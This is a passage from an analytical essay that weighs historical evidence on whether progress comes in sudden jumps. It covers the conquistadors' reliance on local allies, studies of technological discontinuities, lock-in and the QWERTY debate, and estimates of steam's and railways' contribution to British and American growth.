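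**Local allies.** In the summer of 1520, Cortés and his men were driven out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. They returned for the final siege in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 1% of the army or less was Spanish. The allies were not the only change, because Cortés had also built 13 boats to control the lake around the city, and smallpox had struck in the meantime. Still, the comparison shows that Spanish weapons had not been enough without a large allied army.

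The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises that the native peoples were political rivals with aims of their own. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, were old enemies of the Aztecs and were using the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards were using them. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after one side had won a civil war, and he found supporters among the losers.

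Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, says smallpox did as much as military resources and strategy to let Cortés take the capital. Kokotajlo thinks it mattered less, because it arrived after Cortés had already entered the city and seized the emperor, it killed his allies too, and a huge army still defended the city at the end. He is right about the order of events, but the epidemic also killed the new emperor, who had expelled the Spaniards. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived. Their deaths led to the civil war, so disease and political division were not separate causes there.

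Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease and civil war played no part in Albuquerque's success. But that case differs from the others because Albuquerque wanted ports rather than empires, and a fleet can concentrate its guns on one harbour at a time. Kokotajlo also overstates the result when he writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Without Aden, the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to their rivals.

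The way Kokotajlo chose his cases is also a problem. He began with two famous successes and searched for a third, which he found in about twenty minutes. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region can't be a coincidence, and that there were few failures because the Americas had no other empires of that size. But smaller societies were often harder to conquer. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition in Yucatán and fatally wounded its leader. The Spaniards took about 20 years to gain control of northern Yucatán, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche resisted the Spaniards for centuries.

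Those opponents faced the same weapons and many of the same diseases. They had no single ruler to capture and no imperial tribute system for the Spaniards to take over. Cortés and Pizarro seem to have succeeded so fast partly because their enemies were centralised empires with many resentful subjects. The Spaniards' advantages in weapons and experience were probably necessary, but none of them decided the outcome by itself. The conquests support Kokotajlo's claim that a small force doesn't need overwhelming technology, though mainly in places where much larger forces are ready to join it.

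The Spaniards did keep their lead, ruling Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, although they governed through local elites at first and did not capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572. Disease may have helped them more in keeping power than in winning it. Later epidemics, along with forced labour and war, reduced the native population of Mexico by perhaps 80% to 90% within a century, which left far fewer people to drive the conquerors out.

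The Portuguese had no such help in Asia, and their rivals could build equally good ships and guns. Portugal lost Hormuz to a Persian and English force in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641, but kept Goa until 1961.

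## Do technologies advance in jumps, and does one jump supply most of the gain?

People who say that a technology advanced in a jump may mean that its best performance rose suddenly, that many people suddenly began to use it, or that a new firm or country suddenly took the lead. These can happen separately. For example, a laboratory can double the capacity of the best battery without selling any, and a product can spread through a country in five years while hardly improving.

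### Jumps in performance

M'Hamdi and Jeong measured advances in electronic components using 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the value that only the top 1% of each year's products exceeded. They defined the *frontier* as the best of these values up to a given year, and counted an advance whenever the frontier rose by more than 26% between one observed year and the next.

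Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, there were 63 episodes of advance, and 49 of these (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied on average 79.3% of the improvement, measured on a scale where every doubling counts equally.

Chance alone would produce figures similar to these two, although both suggest very concentrated progress. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, 11% of the yearly observations were advances. If advances fell at random in 11% of years, about 89% of episodes would last only one year. The rate in the 29 capabilities may have been higher, but it would have to be about 22% for chance to give the reported 77.8%. The 77.8% figure therefore shows that large advances were uncommon, but it doesn't show that they were unusually brief.

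The 79.3% is high partly because every window starts with a large gain. If yearly gains are independent, follow an exponential distribution like the one in Orr's theory, and average about 12%, then about one year in seven counts as an advance. In this example, the first year supplies a third of the gain on average across all three-year periods, but about 63% in periods that begin with an advance. Gains in the real components are more concentrated than this, but the choice of windows in the example accounts for about two thirds of the difference between 33% and 79%. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their figure does not measure how much of a capability's total gain over its history came from its largest advances, and that someone still has to compare the data with models of smooth progress.

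An advance in one observed year may also consist of many small steps, such as twelve monthly improvements of 2%. Where the catalogues have gaps, one observed year may cover several calendar years.

Other evidence suggests that performance often rises in steps. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets and found periods of little improvement between the rises, rather than one smooth S-shaped curve. Such steps can be hard to see in economy-wide totals. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, argues that technology contributes fairly steadily to the growth of whole economies, even though its path in single industries is often highly discontinuous.

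### Why records come in clusters

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measures progress in attempts instead of years. It covers more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, data-science contests, Formula 1 racing and experiments in which volunteers built wheels. An attempt set a record if it beat all earlier attempts at the same task.

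The domains shared three patterns. Most attempts fell within a few long periods without a record. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution; 10,000 such draws would yield only about ten records. And the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took to arrive.

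Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components. Some attempts are radical resets, which replace every component with a new random version. The others are incremental refinements, which take the best solution so far and replace one component. Once a refinement succeeds, work moves on to the next component, which has plenty of room for improvement, so one record makes another more likely.

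The model's main predictions do not depend on how many attempts are resets. To see why, suppose that people have made 100 attempts and will make 50 more.

- If 10% are resets, there have been 10 resets so far and there will be 5 more. The best of the 15 is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that no new reset beats the old ones is 10/15, or two thirds.
- If 50% are resets, there have been 50 and there will be 25 more. The chance is 50/75, again two thirds.

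The proportion cancels because it affects past and future attempts equally. It also cancels for refinements, but the count of past attempts restarts after each record. If the last record came 20 attempts ago, the chance that the next 50 attempts bring no successful refinement is 20/70. Multiplying this by two thirds gives a 19% chance of no record of either kind. If the last record came only five attempts ago, that chance falls to 6%.

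This result is useful, but it weakens Yin and Wang's conclusion that the interplay of resets and refinements is the key driver of punctuated progress. They also say that the model's main predictions hold when every attempt is a refinement, so clustered records cannot show that radical breakthroughs occurred. Even when the model includes both kinds of attempt, refinements set nearly all the records. With 10,000 attempts divided equally between them, the main terms of the formula give about 540 records from refinements and five from resets.

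The study also counts records without measuring the size of the gains, so it can't show whether one jump supplied most of the progress. A racing car that barely beats the speed record counts as much as a material that superconducts at three times the previous record temperature. A long run of failed attempts also doesn't always mean a long time, since thousands of people may be trying at once.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

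AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of each jump, or "discontinuity", as the number of years by which progress arrived early. Suppose the longest bridge span has been growing by 3 metres a year. Ten years after the last record, a new bridge adds 330 metres. That is 110 years of progress in 10 years, so the discontinuity is 100 years. The researchers call a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if they judge the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point definitely departs from it.

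Researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
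| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

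On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound. These averages are the most direct evidence on how much of the gain comes from jumps, and they suggest that it is usually a minority.

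Explosives are an exception. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives for their weight rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. Even measured in doublings, that one jump supplied about 85% of the progress up to 1945.

The first nuclear weapon still took many steps to develop. Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about how much of the suddenness came from the physics of nuclear energy and how much from scaling up uranium and plutonium production. Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though it considers the evidence weak.

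Some jumps happen because steady progress reaches a threshold. Early aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but they could not cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 their range became long enough, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner because it benefited from all the earlier gains in speed.

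Grace gives a similar explanation for the missile. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Its first crossing therefore had to beat the record by a wide margin, even if rockets had improved gradually. Grace thinks that someone who watched both trends could have predicted this jump. Prediction is harder when no such threshold is known. M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 measures of the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers to a simple forecast of component advances, and the forecast became worse.

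The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researchers assume. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

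In several cases the lasting change was in the growth rate rather than the level, a distinction Hanson stressed in 1998. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then rose by 5.7 a year. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Looking only for a jump at the moment of invention may miss this more important effect.

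Large jumps were most common in features that people do not value for their own sake. AI Impacts examined 16 trends in product features, such as the height of buildings, and 11 of them had a large discontinuity. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for had one. Six is a small number, but individual cases also suggest that a huge lead on one measure may bring little practical advantage. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and the Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was only accurate enough to hit a city.

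### Sudden use from gradual improvement

A jump at the frontier may leave most products where they were. For a typical capability studied by M'Hamdi and Jeong, only 1.46% of product records reached 75% of the frontier's performance. This is a share of products, not sales, but it shows that manufacturers keep offering many components that perform far below the best.

The use of a technology can also jump when its performance improves gradually. In *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, Loch and Huberman (1999) imagine an old and a new technology that both improve in small steps. People repeatedly choose between them, and each technology is more useful to a person when more people use it. As a result, the situation is stable when nearly everyone uses the old technology or nearly everyone uses the new one.

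Suppose using the same technology as everyone else is worth 9.5 points to each person. A new technology starts 5 points behind the old one and gains a point on it every year. After five years the two are equally good, but anyone who switches alone still gives up the 9.5 points. In the 15th year the new technology's lead reaches 10 points, so switching is worthwhile even for someone acting alone, and the whole population changes over. That year's improvement was the same size as every other year's, a fifteenth of the total gain. A historian with sales figures but no measure of performance might easily credit the changeover to a breakthrough in year 15.

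If 10% of the population already used the new technology for reasons of their own, a lead of more than 7.6 points would be enough, and the changeover would come two years earlier. In Loch and Huberman's model, people also judge performance imperfectly, so chance errors can push the population from one situation to the other. If resistance to switching is low, this can happen even before the new technology is as good as the old one. If resistance is high, the superior technology may take a long time to become the standard, or may never become it.

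*A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) recounts what the management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor call the "illusion of resilience": an established technology seems stable while its challenger faces barriers, then quickly loses its place once the challenger overcomes them. They also describe markets in which both technologies stay in use for a long time, so a changeover is not inevitable.

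Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that many apparent breakthroughs begin when someone applies an existing technology to a new use. He calls this speciation, the biologists' word for the splitting off of a new species. In his account, the technology itself may change little at that moment. The new users then want different things from it and may have more money to spend, so it develops quickly in a new direction. Eventually it may become good enough to enter older markets and displace what people use there.

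His example is wireless communication. In the 1880s, Heinrich Hertz built laboratory equipment to produce and detect electromagnetic waves. Guglielmo Marconi and others used much the same principles to send telegraph messages, which was especially valuable for ships, since no cable could reach them. Telegraphy had to work reliably over long distances, whereas Hertz had needed only to detect the waves. Later, engineers who wanted to transmit speech developed transmitters that produced a continuous wave. Each new use looked to the public like a new technology, although much of the technical work had come before or would follow.

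Levinthal's account explains how large commercial changes can start from small technical ones, but the history of one technology cannot show how often this happens. The account also leaves open what counts as a big step. If each new application counts, wireless had several, even though none required a sudden leap in the equipment.

### Do newcomers take the lead?

A new technology may displace an old one while the same firms continue to lead the industry. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied technological change in three American industries (cement, airlines and minicomputers) from their beginnings to 1980. They found long periods of small improvements interrupted by occasional large ones, and they asked whether each large improvement built on the skills of existing firms or made those skills obsolete.

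New firms usually introduced the improvements that made old skills obsolete, while established firms usually introduced those that built on existing skills. The rotary kiln, for instance, required cement makers to learn a different way of working. Jet airliners performed far better than earlier planes, but airlines could still use much of what they knew about running routes and carrying passengers. The size of a jump therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the leading firms will lose their position.

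Tushman and Anderson also found that firms that adopted a major change early grew faster than others, which is evidence that a technical lead can be an advantage. But they had only a few such changes to compare, and it is hard to judge whether a change made old skills obsolete without being influenced by knowing what happened to the firms.

Established firms may also delay adopting a new technology that is available to them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Creative disruption* describes a model by Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz in which switching temporarily disrupts production. A firm that can charge high prices loses more on each missed sale, so it has less reason to switch than a firm in a competitive market. *Strategic Experimentation and Disruptive Technological Change* presents another model, in which firms improve an old and a new technology while learning which has more potential.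 It explains why a change of market leader often accompanies slow adoption of the new technology. If that pattern is common, the technologies that spread fastest are not the most likely to bring a new market leader.

Access to the best existing solution can also help leaders stay ahead. Yin and Wang studied contests in which competitors could not see one another's work. Record holders set new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance of doing so fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. In a separate series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solution as over the same interval when they could not. In the model, leaders have an advantage because they can refine the best solution, while others must beat it without seeing it. But record holders may also be more skilful or persistent,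 so access is probably not the whole explanation.

Access helps explain why a jump can give a large lead that soon disappears. Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts survey, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. It had its own scientists and detailed information from spies.

### When early chance picks the winner

A technology can also gain a lasting lead without any initial advantage. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive to all of them as more people adopt it.

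Suppose that every buyer values their favourite 2.5 points more than the alternative, and that each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. Once A is three adopters ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so every later buyer chooses A and the market is *locked in*. If B gets three ahead first, the market locks in to B.

If A's lead is *x*, where a negative number means that B is ahead, its chance of winning the market is

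(x + 3) / 6.

A's chance of winning starts at one half. It rises to two thirds if the first buyer prefers A, and to five sixths if the second does too. If the first two buyers prefer B instead, A's chance falls to one sixth. The technologies are equally good, but after lock-in the winner gets every new customer, and its success looks like proof that it was better.

A technology that more people prefer can also lose. If 60% of buyers naturally prefer technology A to technology B, B still wins about 23% of the time.

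These results depend heavily on how large a lead a technology needs to tip the market. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, ran Arthur's model with values that require a lead of more than 60 adopters. In that version, B has practically no chance if 60% of buyers prefer A, and it wins only 8% of the time even if 51% do. Early luck therefore matters much more when a few adopters can tip the market or when preferences are almost evenly balanced.

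Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also tested whether a later breakthrough could undo lock-in. After A had captured at least two thirds of a market with more than 2,000 adopters, they made B ten times as attractive in itself and A a tenth as attractive. A kept the market in every run. B broke into the market only when they changed the values by a further factor of ten. In this model, a large advantage can fail because it arrives late, so the lack of a changeover does not show that nobody had a better technology.

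But lock-in almost disappeared when buyers were a little less sensitive to small differences. If people followed their own preferences whenever the difference in market share was below 5%, nine of ten runs escaped lock-in. The result was similar if buyers would abandon their favourite only for a gain of at least 5%. The simulations show that increasing returns can let chance decide the outcome, but whether this happens in a real market depends on details that have to be measured.

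### Was QWERTY the better keyboard?

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* presents the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior technology that became locked in. Economists have debated this claim since 1985, when the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of a small historical accident with lasting effects.

David's account starts with the early typewriters of the 1870s, which jammed if the typist struck neighbouring type bars in quick succession. The inventor Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the letters to reduce jamming, and Remington sold his machine. When people began to learn touch typing in the 1880s, typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each choice reinforced the other. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was much faster. Hardly anyone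 switched to it, even though David cited US Navy tests in which the gain from the new layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, had probably been involved in them. A 1956 government study found that typists retrained on Dvorak's layout took weeks to regain their old speed and then improved less than typists given extra training on QWERTY. Later research on typing movements found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rival keyboards in its early years, including in public typing contests.

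These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard. They do not show that QWERTY was the best layout, and supporters of Dvorak have also questioned the fairness of the 1956 study. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that keeping an inferior standard is not a mistake if the losses from switching would exceed the gains. A keyboard that is 3% faster may not be worth several weeks of retraining.

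In 2013 Neil Kay questioned the other half of David's story, that QWERTY won by chance. He argued that it won because it was very good at keeping the type bars of common letter pairs apart, which the machines of the time needed. He thought QWERTY would win again if history were rerun. This is a strong reply to the idea that any layout might have won. But the advantage disappeared when computers replaced type bars, so it cannot explain why people still use QWERTY. The layout may have won on merit and then survived because everyone already knew it.

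The QWERTY keyboard has kept its lead for well over a century, even though Underwood overtook Remington early in the twentieth century. Underwood's typewriter used the same keyboard as Remington's but let typists see the words as they typed them.

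## Did one invention make the Industrial Revolution?

Between about 1760 and 1850, machines and coal took over much of the work that muscles, water and firewood had done in Britain. Popular histories often credit this Industrial Revolution to one invention, usually James Watt's steam engine. Economic historians can test that idea with records of wages, prices and output, and can estimate what Britain would have lost without a particular invention.

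### How sudden was it?

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person hardly changed between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 1.1% a year until 1801 and by 1.6% a year until 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply reduced such estimates. Crafts's 1985 figures were 0.35% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% a year from 1801 to 1831.

Nobody measured national output at the time, so historians have to add up separate industries, and the total depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose cotton output grows tenfold in 40 years while everything else grows by half. The total grows by about 3% a year if cotton made up 20% of output at the start, but only about 1.7% if it made up 5%. Crafts and Harley gave the fastest-growing industries less weight. Historians also know more about what Britain produced in 1831 than in 1760, so slower growth between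 those dates means Britain was already richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole had thought, and some of the growth must have come before then.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for that earlier growth in two long English records, the real wages of building workers and the size of the population, instead of adding up industries. Land was limited, so wages fell when there were more people to work it and rose when there were fewer. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 England had almost the same wages and population as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together, so productivity must have been rising.

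In the simplest version of their model,

change in log productivity = change in log wage + α × change in log population,

where α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. They estimated α at 0.70 by comparing wages and population just before and after the Black Death. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2^0.7, or 62%.

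In a fuller model that includes capital, estimated productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the last rate is only about half a percent a year.

That figure depends on how land is treated. Coal replaced firewood and some of the work of animals, which need pasture, so population growth put less pressure on land. The working paper behind the article (2021) estimates that land's importance in production fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. If land had stayed as important, the same wages and population would imply productivity growth of 16% per decade instead of 5%. Between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, productivity growth sped up about fivefold if the reduced dependence on land counts as productivity growth, and about two and a half times if it counts as a separate change. Both are within the factor of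 ten at which Hanson thought small changes would still dominate.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the earlier change from their data, but they fixed the later one at 1810 in advance. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that growth began before the Industrial Revolution than it is for when growth sped up again. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts grew larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His dates differ somewhat, but he also finds an early change and a later one. The change was mainly in how fast the economy grew, with no sudden jump in output.

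### Large inventions and small ones

In 1990 the economic historian Joel Mokyr applied punctuated equilibrium to technology. He distinguished *macroinventions*, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from *microinventions*, the small improvements that make an idea cheaper, more reliable or suitable for new uses. He thought microinventions accounted for most gains in productivity, but argued that without macroinventions, people who keep improving the same techniques eventually find little left to improve. He also argued that a radical new device remains a curiosity unless microinventions follow it.

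Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a new kind of machine, and no improvement to a horse-driven pump would have led to it. But early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, so hardly anyone used them except at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. By the middle of the nineteenth century, good pumping engines needed roughly three pounds for the same work.

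Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, roughly halved the coal that the best engines of the time used. Fuel efficiency improved about fifteenfold over the whole period, or nearly four doublings, so the condenser supplied about a quarter of the gain. The rest came from John Smeaton's careful adjustments to Newcomen's design, high-pressure steam and many smaller changes. This calculation leaves out Newcomen's invention of the engine itself, which made the later improvements possible but can't be measured by fuel use.

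Mokyr compared macroinventions to the large, sudden mutations that the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt had proposed in 1940. His theory therefore requires occasional large steps, unlike the Eldredge and Gould theory it was named after.

Mokyr also came to doubt how far the comparison with biology could go. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), he left open whether technology advances gradually or in leaps. He compared useful knowledge to an organism's genes and the techniques people use to its body, but called the analogy inexact and somewhat forced. When a species dies out, its genes disappear, but an abandoned technique can survive in an old textbook and come back into use. Techniques also change the knowledge behind them, as early steam engines changed theoretical physics, and firms and households choose their techniques deliberately. These differences matter for who prevails,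 because an animal species cannot copy its rival's genes the way a firm can copy its rival's machine.

Even the line between large and small inventions is uncertain. Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, describes a continuum between the unwritten tricks that make a technique work and the microinventions that alter its instructions, and says any sharp division would be arbitrary. Macroinventions are also hard to separate from smaller ones, since a historian who looks closely at a macroinvention may find precedents for it.

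### What would Britain have lost without steam?

Economic historians measure the importance of a technology by its *social saving*, an estimate of what an economy would have lost in a given year had it used the next best technology. The basic calculation is

social saving = (cost with the alternative − cost with the technology) × amount used.

Suppose that railways carry 10 billion ton-miles of freight a year at one cent per ton-mile, and that canals and wagons would have charged two cents. The social saving is $100 million a year, or 2% of output in an economy that produces $5 billion a year.

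This simple figure usually overstates the direct loss, because people would have shipped less at the higher price. If they had shipped only 6 billion ton-miles, the loss would have been closer to $80 million, since some of the missing shipments were worth barely more than the one cent railways charged.

In 1978 Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that steam engines had saved Britain only about 0.2% of its national income in 1800. Without them, the economy would have made up the difference in about two months at the growth rates Crafts estimated. The saving was small because there were good alternatives to steam. Water still supplied most industrial power that year, and steam only about a fifth.

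In 2004 Crafts studied steam over a much longer period and estimated how much engines, railways and steamships together added to the growth of output per worker. The last column below shows his yearly figures multiplied by the length of each period.

| Period | Steam's contribution per year | Total over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20% | 4% |
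| 1850–1870 | 0.41% | 8% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31% | 12% |

Only about 4% of steam's contribution up to 1910 came before 1830, so steam cannot have caused the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, though it became very important later. A technology's effect on the whole economy depends on how much it improves and how widely people use it. A technology whose productivity rises by 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, and 1 point when it makes up 10%. By 1870 steam supplied about 90% of Britain's industrial power. Its social saving in 1800 leaves out nearly all of this later effect, and crediting Watt with the effect in 1870 ignores a century of further inventions.

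### Why did the estimates for railways grow?

Robert Fogel made social saving famous in 1964 with a study of American railways, which many historians had thought indispensable. He asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move farm goods by river, canal and wagon instead, allowing for the extra storage needed when canals froze. He concluded that the United States would have lost no more than 2.7% of its national product, less than a year's growth.

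Fogel's method starts with the goods that railways carried, so it can miss changes in where people farmed and made things. In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used a measure called *market access*, which rises when a county can trade more cheaply with other places, especially large ones. A new railway can improve market access even in a county it does not reach, by giving that county's trading partners cheaper connections. They compared changes in market access and farmland values across counties, then calculated that removing all the railways in 1890 would have reduced the value of farmland by 60%. New canals would have prevented little of the loss.

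The 60% is a share of land values, however. The yearly loss was about 3.2% of national product, only slightly more than Fogel's figure. So the new method confirmed that farmers depended heavily on railways but did not greatly change the estimated cost of losing them.

In a 2024 study of manufacturing, Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found a much larger effect. They estimated that without railways, American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower. Fogel had in effect assumed that the workers and capital that railways drew into a business would have been equally valuable elsewhere. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that many counties used too little labour, capital and material, perhaps because businesses could not borrow enough or because firms with little competition kept output low. If an extra $100 of these inputs would produce goods worth $120, then a railway that leads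 manufacturers to use another $1 million of them gains the country $200,000 beyond any saving on freight, and a social saving calculation leaves this out.

Their result is good reason to treat small estimates of social savings, including von Tunzelmann's, as incomplete. But the result depends on how inefficient the economy was to begin with and on how many people and how much capital the country would have had without railways. A large loss from removing railways also doesn't mean that one step produced them, since a railway system combined the steam locomotive with better iron, bridges, signals and tens of thousands of miles of track.

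### A few industries or many?

Cotton machinery may have contributed more than steam did before 1830. In 1981 Deirdre McCloskey estimated that improvements in cotton production accounted for 0.18 percentage points of Britain's 1.19% annual productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. Cotton probably contributed more than any other single industry, but its share was only about 15%. Crafts and Harley's lower growth rates make cotton look more important, because they reduce the total much more than cotton's part. In Crafts and Harley's account, a few modern industries advanced quickly while most of the economy changed slowly.

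In 1997 Peter Temin tested this account with trade records. He reasoned that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive, Britain should have exported those goods and imported other manufactures. But it kept exporting many other manufactures, from hardware to clothing, which suggests that many industries were improving. Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 that Britain had to pay for its growing population's food imports with exports, which could include goods from industries that were not improving much. Their reply means that trade records alone cannot show how many industries were improving. But even the narrow view includes several industries, and cotton itself depended on a series of machines for carding, spinning and weaving.

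### Did one advantage lie behind all the inventions?

Many inventions could still have had a common cause. Robert Allen, for example, argues that British inventors responded to high wages and cheap coal. A machine that replaces workers with fuel or equipment is worth developing only where labour is expensive enough. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, earned its buyer a return of 38% a year in England but only 2.5% in France. On this view, the French had little reason to invent the jenny, even though they could have.

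Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged the argument about wages in 2019. They found that hand spinners, most of whom were women and children, earned very little, so high wages are unlikely to have encouraged invention in spinning. In 2023 Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared 41 English counties and found that industry grew most where wages had been low and skilled mechanics were plentiful. Being close to coal explained little once they allowed for those two conditions.

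The evidence for coal is stronger in comparisons across Europe. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found in 2021 that cities near coalfields grew faster from about 1800, and they credited coal with at least 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. Coal may matter less in comparisons within England because so many English counties could get it cheaply. But the advantage from coal came gradually. Figures that Bouscasse and colleagues take from the historian E. A. Wrigley show that coal provided about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine, and 92% in 1850.

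Another explanation is institutional. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more control over the Crown, had made property safer and laid the foundation for growth. Bouscasse and colleagues test this against the timing of productivity growth. In the simplest version of their model, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and the growth rate changed little afterwards, from 4.2% per decade in 1640–1680 to 4.5% in 1680–1810. The date of the first increase is uncertain, however, and the same model gives a 73% probability that it came before 1680.

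Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson reverse the order, arguing that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights. This fits the timing better, since growth comes before the political change. Timing is less useful against Allen's separate argument that English farmers gained secure rights to their land over several centuries, because a change that slow has no clear date to compare with the start of growth. Even if the Glorious Revolution did not start growth, it may have helped sustain it.

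Mokyr prefers an explanation based on what he calls useful knowledge. He argues that trade and better institutions produced most growth before 1750, because people knew too little about why their techniques worked to keep improving them. They had "iron-making without metallurgy", for example, and mining without geology. Printing, open publication and the movement of skilled workers later made knowledge easier to obtain, so inventors could continue past the point where earlier periods of invention had ended.

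A rival view is that practical skill mattered more than theory. The early spinning machines needed no new science, though the steam engine depended on the discovery that air has weight. Mokyr can answer that his term "useful knowledge" includes craft skill, and the county study supports the importance of mechanics. But a definition that includes both physics and carpentry makes his claim hard to test, because almost any invention will fit it.

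Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer ran a more precise test in 2015. They counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work, in different cities. Cities with more subscribers grew faster once French industrialisation began, while general literacy had no such effect. This is good evidence that advanced knowledge helped, but it also shows that Britain was not the only country that had it. French inventors developed chlorine bleaching and the Jacquard loom. Useful knowledge is therefore a better explanation of why growth continued than of why it began in Britain.

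### Growth phases or steady acceleration?

All these explanations concern one country over a few centuries. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) places the Industrial Revolution in a history of two million years. Hanson finished the first version of the paper three days after his opening post in the mailing-list dispute and revised the paper in 2000.

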